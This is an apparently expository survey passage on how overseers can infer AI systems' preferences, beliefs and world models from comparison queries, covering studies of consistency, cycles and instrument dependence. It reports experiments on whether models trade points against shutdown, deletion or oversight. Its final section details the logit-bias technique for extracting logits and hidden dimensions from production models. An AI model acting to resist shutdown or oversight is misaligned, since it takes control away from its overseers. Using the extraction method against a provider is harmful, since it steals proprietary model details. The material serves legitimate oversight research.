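| Test strong stochastic transitivity | A model prefers A to C less reliably than it prefers A to B or B to C |
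| Use a different instrument | The same model ranks the same outcomes differently |

### Order, wording and format

When the same two outcomes are shown in both orders, a model with a clear preference picks the same outcome each time, while a model swayed by position picks the same letter. Mazeika and colleagues found that when the models had no clear preference, GPT-4o leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet towards "B". Larger models picked by position less often.

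When a model gives the same letter in both orders, averaging the two answers treats the pair as a tie. Mazeika and colleagues defend this by arguing that models use a fixed letter to express indifference. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, whichever was listed first. They also found that averaging the answers made the fitted utilities much better at predicting held-out choices.

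However, a model can choose the same letter in both orders and still have a preference. Suppose that under Bradley–Terry one outcome's score is 1 point higher than another's, but whichever option comes first gets a bonus of 4. The model then chooses the better outcome 99% of the time when it comes first and 5% when it comes second. Averaging the two orders gives 52%, which implies a score gap of only 0.08. GPT-4o's answers about the car also fit this account. It may have preferred either the car or the $3,000, but by too little to overcome the bonus. The improvement in held-out accuracy doesn't show which explanation is right, because averaging removes most of the distortion from position under both.

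An overseer who can see the logits can avoid the problem by converting each order's probability into a score gap before averaging. In the example, the gaps are 5 and −3, and their average is the true gap of 1. Ten replies per order are usually too few for this conversion, since the model will often give the same letter every time. The overseer can also test more amounts of money. If GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when comparing the car with $2,000 and again with $5,000, it could be indifferent in both cases only if it was also indifferent between $2,000 and $5,000.

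Mazeika and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept the same utilities when the prompt changed. They translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors, rephrased the question, replaced "A" and "B" with labels such as "Red" and "Blue", and put the questions after long software engineering logs. The utilities correlated strongly across all these changes.

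This is good evidence for the broad ranking, but a high correlation across 500 very different outcomes is weak evidence about the order of close pairs. Suppose the utilities have a standard deviation of 1, and rewording shifts each one at random with a standard deviation of 0.3. The old and new utilities have a correlation of 0.96, but two outcomes that were 0.3 apart switch order 24% of the time. An overseer who cares about a particular pair should therefore test rewordings of that pair.

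A model may favour the first option because of its position or because of its label, and these biases can't be told apart if the first option is always "A". Changing the labels also helps separate them. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) labels the options with random letters, so that a bias towards one letter can't consistently favour the same item.

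The answer format can matter even when the question stays the same. In a small experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks, including writing a poem, designing a sea creature and several that were plainly harmful. They answered either in free text or in a structured format that forced a choice. A Bradley–Terry model gave each task a score, with "do nothing" fixed at zero. The same tasks scored above and below zero in both formats, but the sizes of the scores often differed. This was partly because both models often refused to choose between two harmful tasks in free text, which left less data on those tasks. Free text also let the models reason before choosing.

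### Cycles

When a model compares three outcomes in pairs, two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so a model that answers at random produces a cycle 25% of the time. A model with a stable ranking can come close to that figure if the outcomes have similar scores. Under Bradley–Terry, three outcomes whose scores are spaced half a point apart give a cycle 21% of the time when the overseer asks about each pair once. The overseer should therefore compare the number of cycles with the number that the fitted model predicts. The low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues report are partly due to their choice of outcomes, since random triples from such a varied list rarely contain three outcomes with similar scores.

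Bradley–Terry noise also makes the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A exactly as likely as its reverse. If one direction is much more common, something other than this noise is producing the cycles.

One possible cause is a voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Suppose a model has three rankings and answers each question using one chosen at random with equal probability.

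| Ranking, best first | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, 2 to 1 | B, 2 to 1 | C, 2 to 1 |

Every ranking is transitive, but the majorities form a cycle. If the overseer asks about each pair once, the cycle in the bottom row appears 30% of the time and its reverse only 4%. A single utility function can't represent the majority cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives A, B and C the same utility, so the model appears indifferent although none of the rankings it uses contains a tie.

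### Strong stochastic transitivity

Strong stochastic transitivity extends the idea of transitivity to choice probabilities. If a model chooses $i$ over $j$ at least half the time, and $j$ over $k$ at least half the time, then

$$P(i \text{ over } k) \ge \max\big(P(i \text{ over } j),\, P(j \text{ over } k)\big).$$

The reason is that the score gap between $i$ and $k$ contains both of the smaller gaps, so it should produce the most reliable choice. The deficit is the amount by which the left side falls short. In the voting example, the model chooses A over B and B over C two-thirds of the time, but A over C only one-third of the time. The deficit is

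$$\frac{2}{3} - \frac{1}{3} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Chawla and colleagues looked for such deficits in seven open-weight models. They asked the models which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. For each task, the models compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items, in both orders and under four wordings.

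Random variation creates some deficits even when one ranking underlies every answer, so the researchers needed a baseline. They calculated each item's average win rate, or Borda count. They then fitted an increasing curve relating the difference between two items' Borda counts to the share of choices each received, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from that curve. The curve can take any increasing shape, so the test doesn't need to assume either logistic or normal noise.

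The real deficits were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every combination of model and task. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

With this much data, even a very small deviation from a single ranking can be statistically significant. When Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each wording and order, the typical excess deficit ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations to 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the runaway car. In the Qwen case, a single ranking is not strictly correct but would be accurate enough for almost any purpose.

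The test also assumes that every item has the same amount of noise. The Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues lets the noise differ between items, so it can produce deficits from a single ranking. Suppose X, Y and Z have average scores of 2, 1 and 0, with a standard deviation of 3 for X and 0.5 for the others. X then beats Y 63% of the time, Y beats Z 92% of the time, and X beats Z only 74% of the time. The deficit is 0.18, even though the ranking never changes. But normal noise of any size can't make the majority choices form a cycle, because the option with the higher average always wins more than half the time. GPT-OSS 20B's answers about the athlete, the executive and the old woman are therefore stronger evidence against a single ranking than a deficit alone.

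Repeating the test within each wording and order showed that the deficits did not come only from mixing the four wordings, but it did not exclude position bias. Within one order, the same member of each pair always comes first, so an item gets any bonus for first place against some rivals and not others. No single score per item can reproduce that pattern. Pooling the two orders solves this problem if the bonus is constant, because the averaged share still rises with the true gap between the items, but the pooled data also mix the wordings. Averaging the two orders separately for each wording would exclude both mixed wordings and a constant position bonus as explanations.

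### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that the deficits arise as in the voting example, because a model draws on several rankings. Their mixture Bradley–Terry model gives every ranking $k$ a weight $\pi_k$ and its own set of scores $\theta_{ik}$. It also allows for a probability $\alpha_k$ that the model picks at random, since language models sometimes reply that they are doing so. The chance of choosing $i$ over $j$ is

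$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2} + \frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right].$$

The fit allows up to five rankings and favours using fewer. Chawla and colleagues summarise the result as an effective number of rankings, which depends on how evenly the weight is spread across them. Two equally weighted rankings give a value of 2, while two rankings weighted 90% and 10% give about 1.4.

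The effective number of components was well above 1 in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and task. On the runaway car dilemmas, it ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, and it was 2.57 for human answers to the same dilemmas. The largest human component, with 59% of the weight, favored sparing children and pregnant women, and another, with 26%, favored sparing doctors and executives.

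With human data, such components are easy to interpret because different people answered. It is less clear what they represent in a language model. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb incompatible values from the many people who wrote their training text and rated their answers. But fitting the mixture also produced several rankings on questions of fact. For DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver ranked third out of 50 cities by population in two components and 41st in the largest one. That looks like confusion about Denver's population, and an overseer who saw the same pattern in moral choices could mistake confusion for a conflict of values.

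To test whether the mixture predicts better than a single Bradley–Terry ranking, Chawla and colleagues removed all the answers about a fifth of the pairs, fitted the mixture to the rest, and repeated this for each fifth. The mixture usually matched or beat the single ranking. It helped most with the runaway car and the half-lives. On jokes it helped little or not at all, even though the fitted mixture had more than one ranking for five of the seven models. The number of rankings is therefore weak evidence unless the mixture also predicts better.

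The researchers also tested the method on simulated data in which they had planted rankings. It recovered one, two or three rankings well. With five, it recovered the most common ranking but was less accurate about the rarer ones, and it failed when random answers dominated or when many rankings closely resembled one another. The highest counts from real models are the least reliable because they are close to five, the most the fit allows. Four of the 28 fits also had convergence problems.

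These simulations all used data generated from the mixture, so they can't show how many rankings the method would report for a model with one ranking and unequal noise. The mixture also doesn't account for every deficit. Gemma 4 31B had clear deficits on the runaway car, but the fit assigned it a single ranking.

### Changing the instrument

A model that always chose the outcome with the longer description would pass every check so far without revealing a stable preference. It would choose the same outcome in both orders and never produce a cycle, and fitted utilities would predict its held-out choices perfectly. Held-out accuracy uses the same prompt for fitting and testing, so any effect the prompt has on every answer improves the score. GPT-4o's 92% shows that its answers to one prompt are predictable. Testing whether those answers reflect a preference that persists beyond that prompt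 requires asking in a different way.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of asking six language models what a described person would pay. One asks for the most the person would pay for an item. The other asks how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to be indifferent between it and another. Suppose two flights are listed at $300 and $320, and a model answers that the traveller would pay at most $400 for the first and $460 for the second. The flights are then worth $100 and $140 more to the traveller than they cost. A consistent model should therefore answer that the second flight's price would have to rise by $40 for the traveller to be indifferent.

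The researchers collected 15 replies to each question about flights, apartments and hotels. For every model, they rejected the hypothesis that a single set of values lay behind the replies. They had given each item its own value instead of deriving it from features, so a poor choice of features can't explain this result. Even the best-fitting values left typical errors of 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The two methods disagreed by more than noise could explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model.

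Reversals were much rarer. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only 2% to 13% of comparisons, so they agreed more on the ranking of offers than on the spacing between them. Fewer rejections don't always mean greater consistency, though. Qwen 3.6 27B had the fewest rejections but also the largest errors on hotels, perhaps because its replies varied too much for the test to detect disagreements. All these judgments were about someone else's preferences, and a model could guess those inconsistently while being consistent about its own.

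In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) asked eight models about outcomes that would affect the models themselves. In each game, a model was told to maximise its points, then picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many. In five of the six games, picking 3 also brought a penalty, such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight, at a level from 0 to 10. In the other game, picking 2 brought free time. A model that weighs the penalty against the points should stop picking 3 as the level rises. Claude Opus 4.1 picked 3 when the deletion level was 0 and stopped at level 1.

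Mikaelson and colleagues judged five of the 48 combinations of model and game (10.4%) to be coherent and found no trade-off in 26 (54.2%). Both figures may understate the models' coherence. A model that picks 3 at every level shows no trade-off, but it may have a stable preference for following the instruction to maximise points. To count as coherent, a model's responses also had to move in the same direction at every step, and with 50 replies per level, sampling error alone can easily shift the share of replies choosing an option by 7 percentage points. GPT-4o's willingness to accept restrictions on its capabilities varied by 90 points across the levels, with a clear downward trend, but it counted as a weak trade-off because the decline was not steady.

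It is hard to compare these results with those of Mazeika and colleagues, because the two studies used different models and outcomes as well as different questions. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, changed only the questions. He put 15 outcomes to eight models, including shutdown, repetitive work and human oversight, using five instruments:

- the forced choice from Mazeika and colleagues;
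- the points game with the cost graded in numbers;
- a points game with the cost graded in words;
- a direct request for an exchange rate between outcomes;
- a request that the model predict its own forthcoming choice.

Five repetitions gave 11,400 scored answers. After putting the scores on a common scale, Hung divided their variance into parts. The part that matters most here is how much models differ in their ranking of the outcomes. Differences that persisted across instruments had a variance of 0.028, and differences that changed with the instrument had a variance of 0.196. The instrument-dependent share is therefore

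$$\frac{0.196}{0.196 + 0.028} \approx 87.6\%,$$

where the final figure uses the unrounded variances. Limited data would produce some apparent dependence even if the instruments agreed perfectly, but in 200 simulated studies of that kind the share averaged 28% and never exceeded 44%.

The generalisability coefficient estimates how far a new set of instruments would reproduce the measured differences between models. With $n$ instruments and $r$ repetitions of each, it is

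$$G = \frac{0.028}{0.028 + \dfrac{0.196}{n} + \dfrac{0.328}{nr}},$$

where 0.328 is the variance between repetitions. A value of 1 would mean that the differences had nothing to do with the choice of instruments or with chance.

| Instruments | Repetitions | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.096 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.516 |
| 38 | 5 | 0.80 |

Hung applies the figure of 0.051 to published studies that use a single instrument. That figure is too low for studies that repeat their questions many times, as Mazeika and colleagues did. But repetition shrinks only the last term of the formula, so one instrument could never score above about 0.12. An overseer with a fixed budget gains much more from new instruments than from extra replies.

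The instruments also have to differ in kind. Averaged over models, the forced choice and the self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and the two points games correlated with each other at 0.86. But the forced choice had almost no correlation with the numerical game (0.01) and a negative one with the verbal game (−0.29). Hung had to write some of the verbal game's wording himself and acknowledges that a mistake there could explain the negative correlation, but it would not explain the near-zero correlation with the numerical game.

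The variances come from only five models, because Claude Opus 4.8 and two others gave too few usable answers. The coefficient measures differences between models, so a preference that all five shared would not count towards it. Hung found no stable differences over the deletion of a model's weights or the loss of its memory between conversations, which could mean that the models held no stable view or that they all held the same one. Differences over human oversight were the most stable, with a coefficient of 0.89.

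The correlations may also be low because the instruments measure different things. A forced choice measures which state of the world a model considers better, while the points game measures how bad an outcome must be before the model disobeys an instruction to maximise points. A model could have settled answers on both and still rank the outcomes differently. Its preferences would then be stable, but an overseer could not use the forced-choice ranking to predict when the model would give up points in the game.

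## Recovering an agent's beliefs about its environment

To predict an agent's choices, an overseer needs to know both its preferences and its beliefs. A delivery agent that avoids a bridge may dislike bridges, or it may expect this one to be closed. Comparison queries can reveal the agent's preferences and also how likely it thinks various events are.

### Matching bets

In the 1920s the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring people's beliefs through their choices between gambles. Suppose the overseer wants to know how likely the delivery agent thinks it is that the bridge will be closed tomorrow. The overseer offers it two bets with the same prize. One pays if the bridge is closed, and the other pays with a known chance $q$, using a random number generator. If the agent's probability for a closure is $p$, the bridge bet has the higher expected utility by

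$$(p - q)\,\big(u(\text{prize}) - u(\text{no prize})\big).$$

An agent that wants the prize at all will therefore choose the bridge bet whenever $p$ is greater than $q$, however much or little it values the prize. The overseer looks for the $q$ at which the agent is indifferent, and can do so by bisection. Here are the answers of an agent whose probability is one-third:

| Known chance of winning | Agent's choice | Its probability must lie between |
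|---|---|---|
| 50% | random number | 0% and 50% |
| 25% | bridge | 25% and 50% |
| 37.5% | random number | 25% and 37.5% |
| 31.25% | bridge | 31.25% and 37.5% |

The last questions are again the hardest for a noisy respondent, but here the overseer can make them easier by offering a larger prize. In the last row, an agent with Bradley–Terry noise picks the better bet 60% of the time if the prize is worth 20 units of utility and 98% of the time if it is worth 200, assuming larger prizes don't also make the answers noisier.

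The statistician Leonard Savage turned Ramsey's idea into a full theory in 1954. His version doesn't need known chances, because the agent can compare bets on different events, such as the bridge being closed and the ferry being late. Savage proved that if an agent's choices among all such bets satisfy certain consistency conditions, it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. Only one set of probabilities then fits its choices, provided that the value of a prize doesn't depend on which event occurs.

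An overseer who uses known chances has to be sure that the agent believes them. The agent also shouldn't be able to influence the event it is betting on. If it can get the bridge closed, a bet on the bridge closing gives it a reason to do so, and its choices will then reflect its plans as well as its expectations.

### When the prize depends on the event

Savage's proviso is the weak point of the method. It doesn't matter whether the agent would like the bridge to be closed, since that affects both bets equally. But suppose the prize is an extra hour for the day's deliveries, and the agent values that hour at $v_c$ if the bridge is closed and at $v_o$ if it is open. The agent is then indifferent between the bets when

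$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{v_c}{v_o}.$$

An agent that thinks a closure has a 20% chance, and values the hour twice as much if the bridge is closed, would give the same answers as those in the table. Doubling the value turns its odds of 1 to 4 into apparent odds of 1 to 2, or a probability of one-third. More generally, expected utility depends only on the product of an event's probability and the utility of what happens in it. Doubling the probability and halving the utility, then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, changes no choice between bets. The doctor's decision to treat a patient raised the same problem in reverse, since an observer could infer the costs from it only by knowing the probabilities.

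The simplest reply is to choose a prize whose value doesn't depend on the event. Points in an unrelated game are better than an extra hour, though it can be hard to know what an unfamiliar AI system considers unrelated. The overseer can also repeat the measurement with several prizes. If the implied probabilities differ, the value of at least one prize depends on the event. But the agent might still value every prize more when the bridge is closed, even if the probabilities agree. Savage's conditions allow this, because they require the agent to rank prizes in the same order whatever happens, but let the value of each prize change.

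The overseer can learn more by asking about hypothetical cases in which the state of the bridge also has a known chance. Suppose a coin flip will decide whether the bridge is closed, and the agent must choose between getting the extra hour only if the bridge is closed and getting it only if the bridge is open. If the agent chooses the first option, it values the hour more when the bridge is closed. To measure how much more, the overseer lowers the chance that the first option delivers the hour until the agent is indifferent between the two. If the agent becomes indifferent when that chance is one-half, the hour is worth twice as much to it with the bridge closed, and the overseer can correct the estimate from one-third to one-fifth. This method assumes that the agent values the hour the same in hypothetical and real cases.

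### Inferring beliefs from choices between goals

Some agents can pursue goals but can't discuss bets. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to recover what such an agent knows about its environment by giving it a choice between two goals and observing only its first move.

Suppose a gate opens 70% of the time when the delivery agent rings the bell. The overseer gives it the following composite goal: either go left first and then have the gate open at most $k$ times in the next $n$ rings, or go right first and then have it open more than $k$ times. Going left or right serves no purpose except to show which option the agent has chosen. The agent can't improve its luck at the gate, so it should choose the option that is more likely to come true. The chances for ten rings come from the binomial distribution:

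| $k$ | At most $k$ openings | More than $k$ openings | First move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | left |

The agent switches between $k = 6$ and $k = 7$, which suggests a probability of about 7/10, though any probability between 0.645 and 0.741 would produce the same switch. With 100 rings the agent switches at $k = 70$, and the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704. Bisection finds the switch in at most four questions for ten rings and seven for 100, so the added precision takes few extra questions, but the agent must be able to handle much longer goals. Every ring adds two steps to the goal, one to return to the gate and ring and one for the result, so 100 rings plus the first move make 201 steps.

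By asking about every action in every state, the overseer can recover the whole table of transition probabilities, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The chance of each result depends only on the current state and action, and never changes.
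- The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.
- For every goal up to a certain length, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat{p}$ is the estimate after asking about $N$ tries, then

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N(1-\delta)}}.$$

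A high failure rate does surprisingly little damage. An agent with a failure rate of 50% may choose the worse option only if it is at least half as likely to succeed as the better one. This can happen near the switch but not far from it. The possible results for the gate and 100 rings are as follows.

| Failure rate | Where the agent may switch | Largest error | Bound from the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
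| 0% | 70 | 0 | 0.046 |
| 20% | 69 to 71 | 0.01 | 0.051 |
| 50% | 68 to 72 | 0.02 | 0.065 |
| 90% | 64 to 76 | 0.06 | 0.145 |

Beliefs about rare events are harder to recover. Suppose a ring might set off an alarm. An agent that expects this once in 200 rings will answer every question about 100 rings exactly like an agent that thinks it never happens. An overseer worried about unlikely accidents would need to ask about much longer tasks.

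The theorem also fails for agents with only one-step goals, such as having the gate open on the next move. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind reveals nothing about the size of any transition probability. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to work, and any choice it makes is compatible with an environment in which all actions work equally well, whatever the probability of success. Ramsey's bets are also one-step choices, but they include a known chance for comparison. The goals with $n$ tries don't need a known chance, because the overseer can calculate how the chance of each option depends on $p$.

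### Simpler goals and an experiment

The goals above are complicated; "at most six openings in ten rings", for example, covers 848 sequences of results. Richens and colleagues also describe a simpler method that compares a run of successes with a run of failures. The gate opens three times in a row with probability 34% and fails to open on a single ring with probability 30%, so the agent should prefer three openings to one failure. The probability of four openings in a row is 24%, so the agent should prefer one failure to four openings. These two preferences are enough to put $p$ between 0.68 and 0.72.

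*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that comparing two such runs is enough to recover every transition probability, with an error that shrinks roughly as $(\log N)/N$. It also extends the original theorem to agents that choose at random, provided their failure rate is below 50%. The rate must be below 50% because an agent that flips a coin between left and right succeeds half the time whatever the gate does, so its choices contain no information about the gate.

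Richens and colleagues tested the simpler method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, each with at most five possible results. They trained agents on several different amounts of randomly gathered experience, with ten agents for each amount, and measured the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 200 | Goal depth 600 |
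|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, but the method still worked. The errors stopped falling at high goal depths, probably because the agents were wrong about the environment. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. If a result has a probability of 0.2, its observed frequency after 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, which is close to the error that remained.

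This suggests that the method recovered the agents' beliefs, including their mistakes. An overseer usually wants to know those beliefs, but the theorem is about the true probabilities. Savage assumed that an agent's choices are consistent and inferred beliefs that might be false, whereas Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds and infer the facts about the environment that it needed to succeed. They point out that the same proof recovers the agent's own model if one assumes that its choices are nearly the best according to that model. The overseer can then measure false beliefs, but has to assume that the agent has a model.

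### Does the agent contain a world model?

The paper's title may overstate the theorem. The theorem shows that the agent's choices determine a world model, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show that the agent uses one, for example to plan.

For example, a look-up table with ten entries can answer the questions about ten rings: right for $k$ from 0 to 6, and left for 7 to 9. The table contains the probability in the sense that anyone who knows the binomial formula can work out from it that the gate opens about 70% of the time. But an agent that only reads off the entries cannot predict what will happen the next time it rings.

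The best argument for the stronger claim is that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no real network could store a separate answer to each. Storing the transition probabilities once and calculating the answers would take far less space. This argument is plausible for an agent that can handle all those goals, but it is not part of the proof, which uses only a small set of goals for each transition. An agent competent only on that set could store its answers in a short table.

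Another reason for caution, according to Cifuentes, is that an agent can move at random after its first move and still have the best possible chance of success. There is no time limit, so it will always get back to the gate and ring eventually. Each question therefore tests whether the agent can compare two probabilities, not whether it can find its way around. Cifuentes notes that the result might not hold if speed counted.

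His extension to environments that the agent can't fully observe holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states. The agent must know the right probabilities to choose well, although it could reach a goal without noticing. This wouldn't follow if the goals referred only to what the agent observes. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, prove a related result that recovers only the probabilities of the agent's observations and requires the overseer to be able to reset the environment.

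An overseer can look for a stored model by changing the environment. If a mechanic repairs the gate so that it opens 90% of the time, an agent that stores this probability in one place should, after learning of the change, revise its answers to all the questions that depend on it. An agent that uses a fixed table would keep giving the old answers. *What environment properties select agents for world modeling* describes a spectrum with such tables at one end and agents that model their environment and adapt to it at the other. An overseer with white-box access could also search the activations. If the theorem's conditions hold, the activations must contain the information in some form, because they produce the agent's choices. A probe might also find knowledge that the questions miss, for instance in an agent that knows how the gate behaves but plans badly.

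### Predicting behaviour in a new environment

One reason to measure an agent's beliefs is to predict what it will do in circumstances nobody has observed. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how far an overseer can do this after seeing the agent's decisions and their results in one environment. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility and has correct beliefs about what each decision does in that environment.

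In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and 40% of patients have high blood pressure. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who also take a second drug that keeps their blood pressure high. The AI knows how the treatments work in patients whose pressure is naturally high. It has never seen what happens when a drug raises the pressure of someone who would otherwise have low pressure, so its beliefs about those patients could be anything. The table shows what it might expect for 100 patients who take the second drug.

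| | Recoveries among the 40 with naturally high pressure | Recoveries among the other 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 40 | 0 to 60 | 40 to 100 |
| Treatment 0 | 20 | 0 to 60 | 20 to 80 |

The AI might believe that treatment 1 leads to as many as 40 fewer recoveries than treatment 0, or as many as 80 more. The difference in the probability of recovery is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes zero, so the overseer can't predict which treatment the AI would choose. Bellot and colleagues prove that the range is exact, meaning that for every value in it, some world model fits everything the overseer has seen. The range would be narrower if naturally high pressure were more common. With the same recovery rates, the overseer could rule out treatment 0 once more than two-thirds of patients had naturally high pressure.

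The range widens if the assumptions are weaker. If the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total, the range is −0.55 to 0.88. If the AI cares about its own idea of health, which agrees with the doctors' measure in at least 90% of the cases the doctors count as healthy, the range is −0.64 to 0.82. Observing the AI in more environments can narrow the range, as it did for reward functions. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not what, the overseer can't rule out any decision, however much behaviour has been recorded.

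Some beliefs remain hidden even in the original environment. One test of fairness is whether the AI thinks a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour can never show that an AI believes it is unfair in this sense, or that it believes it is close to fair.

These limits apply to an overseer who only observes the AI. If the AI can answer questions, the overseer can describe the second drug and ask which treatment the AI would choose. If the AI would act as it answers, one answer may settle what no amount of observation could. The overseer still has to think of the second drug before patients start taking it.

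## Recovering a network's output scores and its map of concepts

A language model's logits, unlike its preferences or beliefs, are numbers that its developer can look up. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered logits from models that OpenAI was selling at the time, and used them to recover part of the network. OpenAI then checked the results. Carlini and colleagues were studying how an attacker might steal trade secrets, but an outside overseer could use the same method.

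### Measuring a logit with a known bias

At a temperature of 0, a language model's output reveals only which token has the highest logit. In early 2024, however, OpenAI and Google let customers set a logit bias, a number added to a chosen token's logit before the model picks its output. OpenAI allowed biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens at once.

Suppose that "blue" has the highest logit after the words "The sky was". Write $z_0$ for its logit and $z_i$ for the logit of "grey". If the overseer adds a bias $b$ to "grey", the model outputs "grey" exactly when

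$$z_i + b > z_0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad b > z_0 - z_i.$$

The smallest bias that makes "grey" win is therefore the gap between the two logits, and the overseer can find it by bisection. Here are the replies if the true gap is 2.7 and the overseer knows that it is below 8:

| Bias on "grey" | Output | The gap must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | grey | 0 and 4 |
| 2 | blue | 2 and 4 |
| 3 | grey | 2 and 3 |
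| 2.5 | blue | 2.5 and 3 |

If the gap is at most $B$, finding it to within $\varepsilon$ takes about $\log_2(B/\varepsilon)$ queries. For a gap of up to 100 and an accuracy of 0.01, that is 14 queries.

The bias has the same role as the known chance in Ramsey's bets. The overseer controls it, and it is on the same scale as the hidden quantity, so adjusting it turns a ranking into a measurement. The last questions, where the scores are nearly tied, are no harder than the first, because a model at temperature 0 has no sampling noise. Only the overall level of the logits remains unknown, and it doesn't affect behaviour, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

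Measuring one token at a time is slow. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's, it would take 1.4 million queries to measure every logit for a single prompt. Carlini and colleagues speed this up by biasing many tokens at once. If token $k$ then wins, its biased logit must be at least as high as every other token's:

$$z_k + b_k \ge z_j + b_j \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Each reply now gives hundreds of inequalities. Because the reply is one of 301 tokens, it can carry up to 8.2 bits instead of one. The algorithm combines the inequalities to narrow the range for each logit, then chooses new biases that give the tokens roughly equal chances of winning. In tests, this recovered about 18 bits per logit using 3.7 queries per logit, whereas bisecting one token at a time recovered about 7 bits using 10 queries. If logits are spread evenly over their range, no method could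 recover 18 bits with fewer than about 3 queries per logit.

### From logits to the size of the hidden layer

The last step of a language model's computation is simple. The earlier layers turn the prompt $p$ into a list of $h$ activations, $g(p)$, and the final layer multiplies this list by a matrix $W$ that has one row per token:

$$z(p) = W\,g(p).$$

The number $h$ is the hidden dimension, which is much smaller than the vocabulary. In the LLaMA models, for example, it is between 4,096 and 8,192, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens.

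This restricts which logit vectors the model can produce. For example, if a model has three tokens and two activations, $a$ and $b$, and its matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), then its logits are $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. The third logit is the sum of the other two for every prompt, so the logit vectors all lie in a plane even though each has three coordinates.

The general version follows from a fact about matrices. Put the logit vectors from $n$ prompts side by side in a matrix $Q$, and the corresponding activations in a matrix $H$. Then

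$$Q = WH, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \operatorname{rank}(Q) \le h,$$

where the rank is the number of independent directions in which the vectors vary. If the prompts are varied enough and $W$ has no redundant columns, the rank equals $h$. The overseer therefore collects logit vectors until each new one is a combination of earlier ones. The number of independent vectors at that point is the hidden dimension.

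Because of rounding errors, no vector is ever an exact combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition, which measures how much the vectors vary in each independent direction, and look for a sharp drop in that variation. Their dimension count was off by at most 1 for five of the six open-weight models they tested. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 dimensions instead of the 768 its designers specified. The method measures how many dimensions a network uses, and at the usual numerical precision GPT-2 Small effectively uses only 757.

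The overseer needs only slightly more than $h$ tokens, not the whole vocabulary. For a hidden dimension of 2,048, that still means measuring about 4.2 million logits, which takes some 16 million queries at 3.7 queries per logit. The overseer must also express every logit relative to the same token, because a reference that changes between prompts can add a spurious dimension.

### The last layer and what remains free

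The same decomposition recovers the final matrix, but only in the form $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible matrix. Further queries cannot remove $G$, because

$$W\,g(p) = (WG)\,\big(G^{-1}g(p)\big).$$

In the tiny example, suppose another network computes the activations $a + b$ and $b$ instead of $a$ and $b$, and its matrix has rows (1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its logits are again $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. The two networks are in the same equivalence class, so an outsider can't tell which one is answering.

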